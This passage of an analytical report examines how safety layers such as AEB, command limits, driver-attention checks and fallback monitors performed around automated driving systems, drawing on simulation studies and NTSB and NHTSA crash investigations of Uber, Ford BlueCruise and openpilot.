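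The curvature fault also gives a rough measure of the noise in the results. It leaves the distance estimate intact, so both versions of AEB had usable data and should have performed about equally. They did when used alone, at 40% and 41%, but with the driver and command limits added, they reached 47% and 53%. If that six-point gap is mostly noise, the best combination did no better than the driver alone, who reached 48%.

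Combining the layers also prevented fewer crashes than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Driver and command limits left 54% of the curvature crashes, and independent AEB alone left 59%. If their effects had been statistically independent, 32% would have remained with both in place, but 47% did. Either the layers tended to prevent crashes in the same runs, or they interfered with each other.

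### When both values were corrupted

The driver alone prevented 69% of crashes when both faults were present, but the driver, command limits and AEB together prevented only 50% to 52%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to AEB's priority over the driver in their simulation. AEB can override someone who is trying to steer back into the lane, and lane departures are the main danger under this fault, but the full counts do not fit this explanation well.

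| Active layers | Crashes prevented | Forward collisions | Lane departures | Runs in which AEB braked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 83 | 10 | 27 | AEB off |
| Driver and command limits | 46 | 9 | 65 | AEB off |
| Driver, command limits and AEB on openpilot's data | 60 | 10 | 50 | 15 |
| Driver, command limits and independent AEB | 62 | 0 | 58 | 50 |

Most of the drop in prevented crashes appears in the second row, where AEB is off. Adding command limits to the driver coincided with 37 fewer prevented crashes, and then adding AEB recovered 14 to 16 of them. With AEB running on openpilot's data, the combination of driver, command limits and AEB prevented 23 fewer crashes than the driver alone. AEB braked in only 15 of those runs, so it could not account for the whole gap even if its braking had caused a crash every time.

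Command limits aren't an obvious cause either. If they had blocked the driver's corrective steering, they should have done the same under the curvature fault alone, where adding them raised lane departures only from 62 to 65.

Another odd result is that the driver coped better with two faults than with either one alone. Two faults may give the driver more cues, and braking for the vehicle ahead leaves more time to correct the steering. The 69% is repeatable, since the driver prevented between 68% and 71% of these crashes at three shorter reaction times. The 38% for driver and command limits was not repeated in this way, so that batch of runs may have differed in some unnoticed way.

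Testing the driver and AEB without command limits would help show whether AEB's priority or the limits cause the loss. That pair should prevent about half of the crashes if AEB's priority is the cause, and do at least as well as the driver alone if the limits are. Chen and colleagues did not test that combination or command limits by themselves.

Giving AEB priority over the driver may still have done some harm. The driver steered in 39 runs with command limits alone but in 15 once independent AEB was active, as expected if AEB often took control first. Lane departures, however, fell from 65 to 58. This set of layers did worse than an attentive driver alone, but the results don't show that AEB was the reason.

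### Reaction time and road grip

The researchers repeated the driver-only runs with reaction times from 1.0 to 3.5 seconds.

| Reaction time | Distance fault | Curvature fault | Both faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 53% | 78% | 71% |
| 1.5 s | 55% | 56% | 70% |
| 2.0 s | 55% | 58% | 68% |
| 2.5 s | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| 3.0 s | 43% | 53% | 61% |
| 3.5 s | 42% | 40% | 53% |

A quick driver reaction helped most against the curvature fault, since a car can drift out of its lane within two seconds. Against the distance fault, even a one-second reaction prevented barely half of the crashes. The driver's cue must often have come too late or not at all, because the warning comes late when a car appears 38 m farther away than it is.

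The figures don't fall steadily. Against two of the three faults, drivers who took 3.0 seconds did slightly better than those who took 2.5 seconds, which is another sign of noise.

For road grip, the researchers used the driver, command limits and AEB on openpilot's data. They did not report results for both faults together.

| Road grip | Distance fault | Curvature fault |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 51% | 47% |
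| 75% of normal | 52% | 44% |
| 50%, as in heavy rain | 48% | 46% |
| 25%, as on ice | 43% | 18% |

On ice, with a quarter of the normal grip, a car needs about 100 m to stop from 50 mph, but prevention of distance-fault crashes fell by only eight percentage points. This is largely because the vehicle ahead is moving, so the car only has to slow to that vehicle's speed. Losing 20 mph on ice uses up only about 16 m of the gap. The layers lost more than half of their effect when the steering had to be corrected, which takes sideways grip.

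Rain and ice also blur camera images, but these runs changed only the grip. Chen and colleagues could not vary the light, because the extra rendering software made openpilot drive badly even without a fault. The test therefore omits glare and darkness, which can defeat several layers at once.

### How far to trust the percentages

With 120 runs, a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points if all the runs are independent. But the runs are ten repeats of 12 situations, and if the repeats came out nearly alike, the margin could approach 28 points. The difference between the 100% for independent AEB and the 19% for AEB on corrupted data is still unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the differences among results between 40% and 55% could be.

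The published table also contains errors. The driver-only results for the distance fault add up to 92% instead of 100%, probably because the 59.17% for forward collisions was misprinted as 51.17%. Some other percentages cannot come from 120 runs, such as 47.27%, which matches 52 of 110. A few runs may have failed and gone unreported.

Unlike a real driver, who may be distracted, the simulated driver never looks at a phone, so the test didn't include a driver-attention check. If a real driver were looking away in a fifth of these emergencies and prevented nothing in those cases, the 40% figure for distance faults would fall to 32%. But in other ways the simulated driver is clumsier than a person, who might brake and steer at the same time.

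Needless interventions probably occurred in this test, but they did no harm because no vehicle was following. Even without a fault, openpilot came within 0.5 m of a lane line in four of the six scenarios, close enough to make the simulated driver grab the wheel.

The fixed priority order is an assumption too. In *SAE Level 2 ADAS Performance in Specific Crash-Imminent Scenarios*, Beale, Kefauver and colleagues (2026) drove four Level 2 cars toward other vehicles on a test track. The handover from the Level 2 speed control to active safety systems, such as AEB, worked differently in each car, so a single rule in a simulator cannot represent all four.

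### The same group's cruise-control study

An earlier study from the same group, *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), tested speed control alone. It used openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA simulator, with the car starting at 60 mph, 75 m behind a slower vehicle. In the hardest set of 1,000 runs, a corrupted distance estimate always caused a crash when no safety layers were active.

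| Fault | AEB setting, with driver and command limits active | Crashes prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted distance | AEB has its own camera | 51.3% |
| Corrupted distance | AEB shares the corrupted camera | 17.4% |
| Corrupted distance | AEB off | 17.4% |
| Corrupted acceleration command | AEB shares openpilot's camera | 79.7% |
| Corrupted acceleration command | AEB off | 18.1% |

AEB that shared the corrupted camera was no more effective than no AEB. AEB with its own camera braked in every run, but too late in almost half of them. The researchers attribute this to the distance error building up gradually, so that the car drifted into danger without the abrupt change that would have triggered AEB sooner. The perfect score in the later test therefore depended on how the fault developed and on the speeds involved, as well as on independent data.

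The last two rows of the table support the earlier point that AEB can share the model's perception and still correct a wrong command. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' version of openpilot, a speed rule that uses the model's lead-car estimate removed about 80% of front collisions. Closed-loop training, in which the model practices on situations that its own driving produces, cut lateral failures from 56 scenes to 16 but left front collisions at 15. This training gave the model no target for slowing down, and the researchers did not test whether closed-loop training could teach it to brake.

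### Tests on newer driving models

In the tests above, researchers deliberately made the model fail. Several recent studies instead add safety layers to models that make mistakes on their own, which gives a more natural mix of failures.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added AEB to a driving model built on a vision-language model. Their AEB has its own object detector, which learned from a separate collection of ordinary photographs, but it looks through the same front camera. It estimates the deceleration needed to avoid the vehicle ahead:

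required deceleration = c² / (2g), where g = d − 2.5 m − 0.4 s × c

Here d is the gap and c is the closing speed. The 2.5 m is a safety margin, and the 0.4 seconds allows for delay. AEB brakes when the required deceleration exceeds 3 m/s². A car that is 23 m behind another and closing at 4 m/s needs to decelerate at only 0.4 m/s², so this AEB does not brake, whereas Chen and colleagues' formulas would command 90% braking at 50 mph.

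The researchers also had to write a rule for releasing the brakes. The model's plan lists where the car should be at each moment, so after braking, the car is far behind the plan. Without the rule, it would accelerate to catch up, heading toward the obstacle it had just braked for. The system therefore briefly holds the car's speed and has the model plan again.

The table compares the same 150 reconstructed scenes with and without AEB, using the first of two sets of runs.

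| Outcome | Scenes without AEB | Scenes with AEB |
|---|---|---|
| At-fault collision | 35 | 12 |
| Hit from behind | 15 | 25 |
| Left the road or strayed too far from the route | 34 | 38 |
| Too little progress | 1 | 5 |
| No failure | 65 | 70 |

With AEB, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds, but total collisions fell by only about a quarter, from 50 to 37. Of the 35 scenes that had an at-fault collision without AEB, 11 ended with another vehicle hitting the car from behind instead, and only 9 became drives without any failure. Three scenes that had gone well without AEB ended in an at-fault collision with it.

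The simulator exaggerates the rear-end crashes because the other vehicles replay recorded movements and cannot brake for the car in front, while real drivers would avoid some of these crashes. Hiratsuka and colleagues still call abrupt braking a hazard in real traffic, and point out that the challenge's scoring rewards it because being hit from behind doesn't count as the car's fault.

The benefit may also be smaller on new roads, because the researchers tuned AEB on the same 150 scenes. Their first settings would have braked at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but would also have braked needlessly in 29 of 46 drives without incident, mostly for cars parked at the curb. They then narrowed the zone that AEB checks for obstacles. Half of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 m to the side, which entered the narrower zone too late or never.

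*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) combines five rules in one layer, covering obstacles on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed. Each rule sets a bound on the command, and the strictest bound applies. This avoids a fixed ranking of layers, but the rules can only make the car drive slower or straighter.

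The researchers tested the rules on TFv6, a driving model that uses cameras, lidar and radar, in CARLA scenarios with rare hazards. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%. Collisions with vehicles fell only from 4.7% to 3.3%, a drop that could be due to chance. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72% to 92%, and more routes ran out of time. In one example, the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, and the rules could only stop the car there because they cannot propose a different path.

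With the rules added, the share of routes that the car completed without a serious failure rose from 70.7% to 81.3% on hazards staged in an unfamiliar way, where the model was weaker. On familiar versions of the same hazards, the share fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The comparison is imperfect because the results without the rules come from a public leaderboard, not the researchers' own runs.

A fallback that can steer may avoid some of the standstills. *Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs a monitor with a conventional planner that can route the car around an obstacle. The monitor predicts the next three seconds of movement and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and a car that is stuck. The planner takes over when enough recent checks show danger, and the driving model regains control only after an unbroken series of safe checks.

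Across three end-to-end models, *Argus* prevented 64% of violations, which include running stop signs and red lights. The learned monitor in Chen and colleagues' test prevented 23% to 40% of crashes. The faults differ too much for a direct comparison, but *Argus* probably benefits from having a fallback planner that can keep the car on the road and from not returning control after a single moment of agreement. One of its two benchmarks also supplied the exact positions of everything nearby, an advantage no real car has.

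Crossing traffic remains hard for combined systems. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a monitor linked to emergency braking. When a vehicle ahead braked, the system commanded braking in all but 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. In what appears to be the test with crossing vehicles, it commanded braking in only 26,276 of 34,663, or 76%. A command to brake is also a weaker result than an avoided crash. The system braked unnecessarily in four of the 18 cases in the braking-vehicle test where the car didn't need to brake, but 18 cases are too few to judge how often false activations occur.

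### Replaying recorded crashes

Re-simulation starts from crashes that really happened and asks how they would have ended with a safety layer on board. Ranjbar (2021), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, applied it to German crash records. For AEB, the method has five steps:

1. Reconstruct how the vehicles and people moved before the crash.
2. Use a model of the sensor to work out when the system would have detected the danger.
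3. Apply the system's braking rule.
4. Calculate the car's new path and speed.
5. Estimate the injuries from the new impact speed, or count the crash as avoided.

Simulating a forward collision warning needs an added model of how a driver responds to the alert. Ranjbar also combined AEB with an airbag for cyclists hit by cars, and then combined several systems to imitate a highly automated car.

Simulating layers together on recorded crashes accounts for their overlap better than multiplying their separate failure rates does. Suppose AEB would have prevented 50 of 100 recorded crashes and a warning would have prevented 40, with 30 crashes on both lists. Simulating both on the same records gives 60 prevented crashes, while multiplying the failure rates predicts 70. Engineers can use the 40 remaining crashes to identify what the next layer should address. The injury estimates also include the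 benefit of a layer that only makes a crash less severe.

The results depend on the driver model. A model that always responds after 2.5 seconds will overstate the value of a warning if many real drivers respond later or ignore it. Crash records also include only drives that ended in a crash, so they cannot be used to find crashes that a layer would cause, as Ranjbar acknowledges.

*Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data* (2026) fills part of that gap by replaying normal drives as well as crashes. The car follows the recording until AEB triggers, then a braking model takes over. On normal drives, each false activation lowers the drive's score in proportion to the speed the car loses, so slowing from 20 to 15 m/s for no reason reduces it from 100 to 75. The developers then ran the system in real cars for 10 million km in "shadow mode", in which it recorded when it would have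 braked but didn't apply the brakes.

Replay works less well when a layer acts early, because the other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does. Most of the crash records also come from human drivers. To test layers for a learned driving model, engineers would need recordings of that model's failures, as in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment, and would have to collect new ones each time they retrain it.

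## Overrides, disabled layers and crashes in which several layers failed

On the road, manufacturers, developers and drivers choose which layers are active and which command takes priority, as researchers do in a simulator. Crash investigations show some of the results. In a 2018 crash, a developer had switched off the car's factory AEB. In two crashes in 2024, neither the car nor the driver braked, although AEB and the attention check were both on.

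### Which command wins

Arbitration is needed when commands conflict, for example when a driving model commands a steady speed while AEB commands full braking and the driver turns the wheel. Engineers have to rank these commands in advance.

If the layers disagree only about braking, the car can obey the strongest command. AEB can then stop the car when the driving model misses an obstacle, but the car also brakes for every layer's false activations. If two layers each brake needlessly 5 times per million kilometers, on different occasions, the car brakes needlessly 10 times over that distance. Steering has no equally simple rule, because a compromise between swerving left and swerving right would send the car straight at the obstacle.

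| Rule | Case for it | Situation in which it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| AEB outranks the driving model | The model may keep accelerating toward an obstacle it has missed | AEB brakes for an overhead sign, and the model can't cancel it |
| The driver outranks AEB | The driver may recognize a false activation or have room to steer around the obstacle | The driver presses the accelerator by mistake |
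| AEB outranks the driver | The driver may be distracted or may brake too gently | The driver is trying to steer away |
| One layer switches off while another is active | Two controllers can't compete for the brakes | The active layer fails and has no backup |

Braking and turning share the same tire grip, so AEB can obstruct a driver who is steering. If the tires can produce a combined acceleration of 9.8 m/s² and AEB uses 9 m/s², only 3.9 m/s² remains for turning. Chen and colleagues suspected a conflict between AEB and the steering driver in their simulations, but their results don't establish it.

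The two fatal Ford crashes described below involved cars that let the driver override AEB by steering or pressing the accelerator. An accelerator press is hard to interpret because the pedal sensor measures only how far the pedal has moved, not whether the driver meant to move it. Drivers can have good reasons to press the pedal, for example when cruise control slows for a car already turning off the road.

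The NTSB found that the driver of a Tesla that crashed in Texas in 2026 had pressed the accelerator and overridden the automation. After such an override, the driving model can no longer slow the car, even if the model has detected the hazard. A car that did not respond to the pedal would also be dangerous, for example if the driver had to get clear of a railroad crossing. One compromise is to let the pedal override the driving model at once but override AEB only after a longer or harder press. This protects against a brief mistake, but it also delays a driver who is right to override. At 50 mph, the car travels 22 m during each second of delay.

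### The disabled AEB in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road at night. The car, a Volvo XC90, came with collision warning and AEB, but Uber had set both to turn off whenever the computer was driving.

According to the NTSB's 2019 report on the crash, Uber gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Uber's radar used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so the signals could interfere. Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems, and disabling one of them avoided that conflict.

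Uber's system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and didn't predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognized the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but a function meant to prevent false activations held back the response for one second. The car hit her at 39 mph. The only other layer was the operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone until about a second before impact.

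Volvo later simulated the crash with its AEB switched on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Uber later changed its cars so that Volvo's AEB could stay on during computer control, which shows that engineers could resolve the conflict.

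### San Antonio: two alerts and no braking

In each of the two 2024 crashes, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph at night. The two crashes killed three people. BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with lane centering and is not an end-to-end driving model, but it has the same kinds of safety layers around it as those models do. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes from the cars' recorders.

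The first crash happened on February 24, 2024, on Interstate 10 in San Antonio. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the center lane, and investigators could not establish why. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit. The road was straight, dry and lit, and at least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. The Ford driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet (396 m), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph. Another driver had just avoided the Honda by changing lanes.

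The table combines the recorded times with distances calculated from a steady 74.7 mph.

| Time before impact | Distance to the Honda | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 s | 968 m | The attention check gives a visual and audible alert |
| 12 s | 396 m | The Honda comes into the line of sight |
| 8 s | 267 m | The attention check gives a second alert |
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | 167 to 120 m | The driver looks at the center screen |
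| 3.6 to 3.2 s | 120 to 107 m | The driver looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | 107 to 53 m | The driver looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | 53 to 40 m | The driver looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | 40 to 7 m | The driver looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 s | 7 to 0 m | The driver looks at the road |

Each alert meant that the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8. He had been following on-screen directions to a charging station. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

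A driver with a 2.5-second reaction time who brakes at 8 m/s² needs 153 m to stop from that speed, so he would have had to notice the Honda at least 4.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The detailed gaze record starts when it was almost too late to stop. If the driver had recognized the danger in his first recorded glance at the road, 3.6 seconds before impact, he would still have hit the Honda at about 51 mph.

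The second alert, however, came early enough. A driver who looked up then and kept watching had 267 m, far more than needed. The check did not escalate further, so this driver probably looked up, but only briefly.

AEB was on but never requested braking. The reason is unknown because the module that stores what the camera and radar detected recorded nothing from the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards. The driver recalled no warning, and no surviving record shows whether the car gave one.

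### Philadelphia: detection 0.4 seconds before impact

The second crash happened at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing both men, who were outside their cars or getting out. The NTSB estimates the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, roughly twice the legal limit.

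This time the module worked, and it saved data every 0.2 seconds for the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 86 s | BlueCruise enters hands-free mode at 78 mph |
| 26 s | The attention check gives a visual and audible alert |
| 23 s | The driver's eyes are back on the road, according to the check |
| 5 s to impact | The check places her gaze on the windshield and rates her attentive |
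| 2.0 s | An interior photograph shows her holding an object that looks like a phone |
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | The sensors track a moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | The module records no vehicle ahead |
| 0.4 s | The sensors detect a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, with a confidence of 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 s | The stationary vehicle is 8 m ahead, still with a confidence of 0 |
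| Less than 0.2 s | The system requests a forward collision warning |

The moving vehicle was probably a Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It may have hidden them from the Ford's driver and sensors, but two seconds of data is too little to show when it changed lanes.

Even without the Genesis in the way, the road's shape limited the view of the Elantra to about 160 m. At 71 mph, a driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react needs about 142 m to stop, so even an attentive driver had only half a second to spare. At the posted 45 mph, the same driver would have had about four seconds. The NTSB's conclusion that the driver had adequate opportunity to respond is convincing at the speed limit but less certain at 72 mph, although an attentive driver could still have braked and reduced the impact.

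### Why neither car braked

Ford designed the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, unless the sensors had previously detected them moving, because a false detection at that speed could cause sudden braking in traffic. The owner's manual doesn't mention this limit. Both cars were traveling faster than 65 mph, so AEB was the only layer that could brake hard for the obstacle without the driver.

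Ford's AEB combines camera and radar data and requires the highest confidence level, 5 out of 5, before it brakes. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera system detected no threat, and the NTSB thinks the late detection came from the radar alone. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current AEB systems to identify and brake for a stationary vehicle in such conditions.

But the strict confidence requirement made little difference in Philadelphia. With 0.4 seconds and 15 m left, full braking at 9.8 m/s² would have cut the impact speed only to a little over 60 mph. To stop in time, AEB would have had to start braking about 1.6 seconds before impact, when the module recorded no vehicle ahead, so a lower threshold could not have helped without earlier detection. The module logs only the vehicle that the system treats as directly ahead in the lane, so the sensors may have detected the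 Elantra sooner without placing it in the Ford's path.

Buyers could have learned little about this situation from safety ratings. The Mach-E did well in tests with a stopped vehicle, but the American AEB tests went up to only 25 mph and Euro NCAP's to about 50 mph.

The new federal standard, FMVSS 127, would partly close this gap. It requires AEB to prevent collisions at speeds up to 62 mph. Both cars were going faster, so the system would only have had to activate. The NTSB calculated that a car braking from 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it began braking 146 feet (45 m) away, the distance it needs to stop from 62 mph. In a crash study that the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is 76% at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph.

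The failures had shared causes. High speed put the cruise control outside its range, made detection harder for AEB and left the driver less time to react. Darkness made the vehicles harder for both the camera and the driver to recognize. Radar has trouble with stationary vehicles, and drivers don't expect them on an empty highway. Multiplying the layers' separate miss rates would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that they all fail in such a scene.

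### What the attention check missed

Ford's check restarted its 5-second countdown whenever the driver looked toward the road for at least 0.2 seconds. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for a total of only one second in the last five, in three glances of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Those glances were too short for him to recognize a stopped vehicle but long enough to reset the countdown. The check rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

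The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. This estimate is slightly too high, because each alert comes at the end of a long glance and most of the first glance happened before the 30 seconds began. The records still show that he looked away for at least 10 of those seconds, and possibly more.

Euro NCAP's criteria are stricter. To earn credit, a car must warn a driver who looks away for 3 seconds continuously or for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets the count. Under the 3-second limit, the second San Antonio alert would have come at least two seconds sooner. The 10-second limit might have triggered another alert in time, but that depends partly on where the driver looked between 8 and 5 seconds before impact, which no recorder captured.

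In Philadelphia, the problem was that the camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it can't detect a phone held at the top of the wheel. Investigators had another driver sit in the same posture in another Mach-E and look at a phone held there, both upright and sideways. The check consistently classified him as looking at the windshield. It correctly detected when he looked at the top of the dashboard, just below the glass.

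The check wasn't designed to detect alcohol or drowsiness either. Ford has a separate feature that detects drowsiness from variations in the driver's steering, so it doesn't work during hands-free driving, when the driver has the least to do.

The NTSB wants the driver check in Ford's new vehicles to meet the requirements it asked NHTSA to set for the whole industry, including earlier alerts. The warning about accumulated short glances best fits the San Antonio crash. Phone detection best fits the Philadelphia crash, although neither measure would have addressed that driver's intoxication.

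### Whether Level 2 should require AEB

Mach-E drivers could turn AEB off after starting the car and still use BlueCruise. AEB came back on at the next start. The NTSB wants Ford to make BlueCruise in new vehicles available only while AEB is on. It also asked the Department of Transportation to give all manufacturers guidelines on running such safety systems together.

This requirement would not have prevented either crash, since AEB was on in both cars and did nothing. The NTSB argues that drivers tend to pay less attention when a Level 2 system is on, so that is a bad time to remove a backup. The board also cites a 2024 IIHS study of Nissan and BMW models, which found that cars with Level 2 systems did not crash less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. If Level 2 is mainly a convenience, a driver who cannot use it because AEB is off gives up little safety.

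Drivers can have legitimate reasons to turn AEB off, such as a faulty sensor that causes false activations. They can still drive without BlueCruise, so requiring AEB to be on when BlueCruise is in use inconveniences them little. The benefit of this requirement is hard to estimate without knowing how many drivers turn AEB off.

Ford has already made part of the change. Noble reports in *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* that BlueCruise version 1.4 and later works only with AEB enabled. Both crashed cars ran version 1.0, the newest available for them at the time. Ford pointed out that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and called alcohol impairment a key factor.

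That reply is accurate about defects but leaves out much of the board's case. Police found no sign that the Ford driver in San Antonio was intoxicated; the Honda driver had been drinking. According to Noble, Ford also maintained that the way AEB and its speed-limiting cruise control worked was not a factor in either crash. But the NTSB listed as contributing causes the failure of the automation, including AEB, to detect the Honda in San Antonio and Ford's poor integration of speed control with BlueCruise in Philadelphia.

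Speed control might have made more difference in Philadelphia than an AEB requirement. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control can read speed-limit signs and adjust the car's speed, but drivers can set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph, and BlueCruise works without it. The Ford was traveling 27 mph over the limit, so the NTSB infers that the feature was off. Even at its most permissive setting, it would have held the car to 65 mph if the camera had read the signs. The cruise control was designed to ignore the Elantra at the Ford's actual speed but not at 65 mph, although the sensors would still have had to detect it. At the 45 mph limit, the Ford's speed would have been within the range of existing AEB tests.

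The 80 mph maximum that Ford cites for BlueCruise applies only to hands-free mode. Mach-E drivers with their hands on the wheel could use BlueCruise at up to 113 mph, well above the 90 mph at which FMVSS 127 stops requiring AEB to activate. The NTSB therefore wants the federal guidelines to tie the maximum speed of Level 2 systems to what all their safety layers can handle.

### The openpilot investigation

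On September 21, 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation, PE26007, into comma.ai's devices and the openpilot software that runs on them. It covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes, in which three people died and 11 were injured, according to 汽车商业评论's *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026). Lambert describes all five as crashes into stopped vehicles, while 汽车商业评论 says the cars may have failed to detect or respond to stationary, slow or merging vehicles.

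One of the two fatal crashes appears to have happened in Ascension Parish, Louisiana, in February 2026. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a 2022 Toyota RAV4 that hit an empty police car. The police car was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on while officers dealt with another accident. Two back-seat passengers in the Toyota died.

The Toyota was running FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified by outside developers. NHTSA believes modified versions may also have been involved in some of the other crashes. Because openpilot's code is public, anyone can change how it brakes or monitors the driver. On its safety page, comma.ai discourages versions that remove or weaken its safety code. The company had not answered TechCrunch's questions about the crashes. If a modified version inherited openpilot's driving model, a failure to detect a stopped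 car could come from the original software. If its developers had changed the braking rules or the attention check, the original might have behaved differently. NHTSA needs the exact software version from each car to tell these cases apart.

Anyone assessing a crash also needs to know which system was controlling the speed. As 汽车商业评论 points out, a device that is switched on is not necessarily driving, and on some cars openpilot only steers while the factory cruise control brakes. If that cruise control ignores stationary vehicles at high speed, as Ford's does, a crash into a stopped car may be due more to the factory system than to openpilot.

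Whether the factory AEB was active matters just as much. comma.ai intends openpilot to leave factory AEB in place on supported cars. On cars where openpilot's own speed control is still experimental, however, the settings menu warns that switching it on will disable AEB. An owner who switches it on replaces a separate braking layer with a driving model that comma.ai warns may perform poorly when a vehicle in the lane isn't moving.

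The loss is large because openpilot's command limits rule out emergency braking. With AEB off, only the driver can brake harder.

According to TechRadar's *Comma’s self-driving car kit faces federal probe*, Comma's kit works with more than 350 models from 27 automakers. Each model has its own factory braking system, so a test of openpilot on one car doesn't show which layers remain active on another. An automaker that builds both the driving system and AEB has far fewer combinations to check.

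### What crash files leave out

Crash files are good evidence of how layers fail. The 0.2-second reset in Ford's attention check is a design weakness however many crashes it contributed to. But the files can't show how often a layer works, because a crash that a layer prevents usually leaves no file. For example, an AEB system that prevents 98% of 1,000 potential crashes and one that prevents half of 40 would each leave 20 crashes to investigate.

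Many crashes that do happen also go unreported. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash, including those that kill someone, set off an airbag or require a vehicle to be towed. But manufacturers can report only the crashes they find out about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called.

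From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and other incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars sent the first notice in 83% of its cases. Ford's data programs don't transmit whether the airbags have deployed, and those programs were the source of at most two of Ford's reports. The difference in numbers is therefore weak evidence of which system is safer. In August 2025 NHTSA also opened an audit of whether Tesla reports on time, described in NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025).

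A report can also arrive on time without explaining the crash, as with Tesla's redacted accounts of the two cars that stopped in freeway lanes. Redaction can protect trade secrets and personal details, but in these cases it removes the information needed to identify which layer failed.

Even with its access, the NTSB could not get all the relevant data. Ford had to decrypt the data from the cars' modules, and without its help investigators could not have confirmed that BlueCruise was on. None of the recorders stored whether the speed-limiting cruise control was active. A 2024 federal rule lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds, but it doesn't require any data about automation. The European Union already requires new cars to record the status of their safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash.

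The NTSB asked NHTSA to require vehicles to notify manufacturers of crashes automatically and to record when Level 2 systems were on, what alerts they gave and what faults occurred.

Some information about prevented crashes already exists, because the modules in Ford's cars can also save data when AEB brakes and no crash follows. If manufacturers reported those events along with the distance driven in Level 2 mode, researchers could begin to estimate coverage. They would still have to separate the interventions that prevented a crash from false activations.
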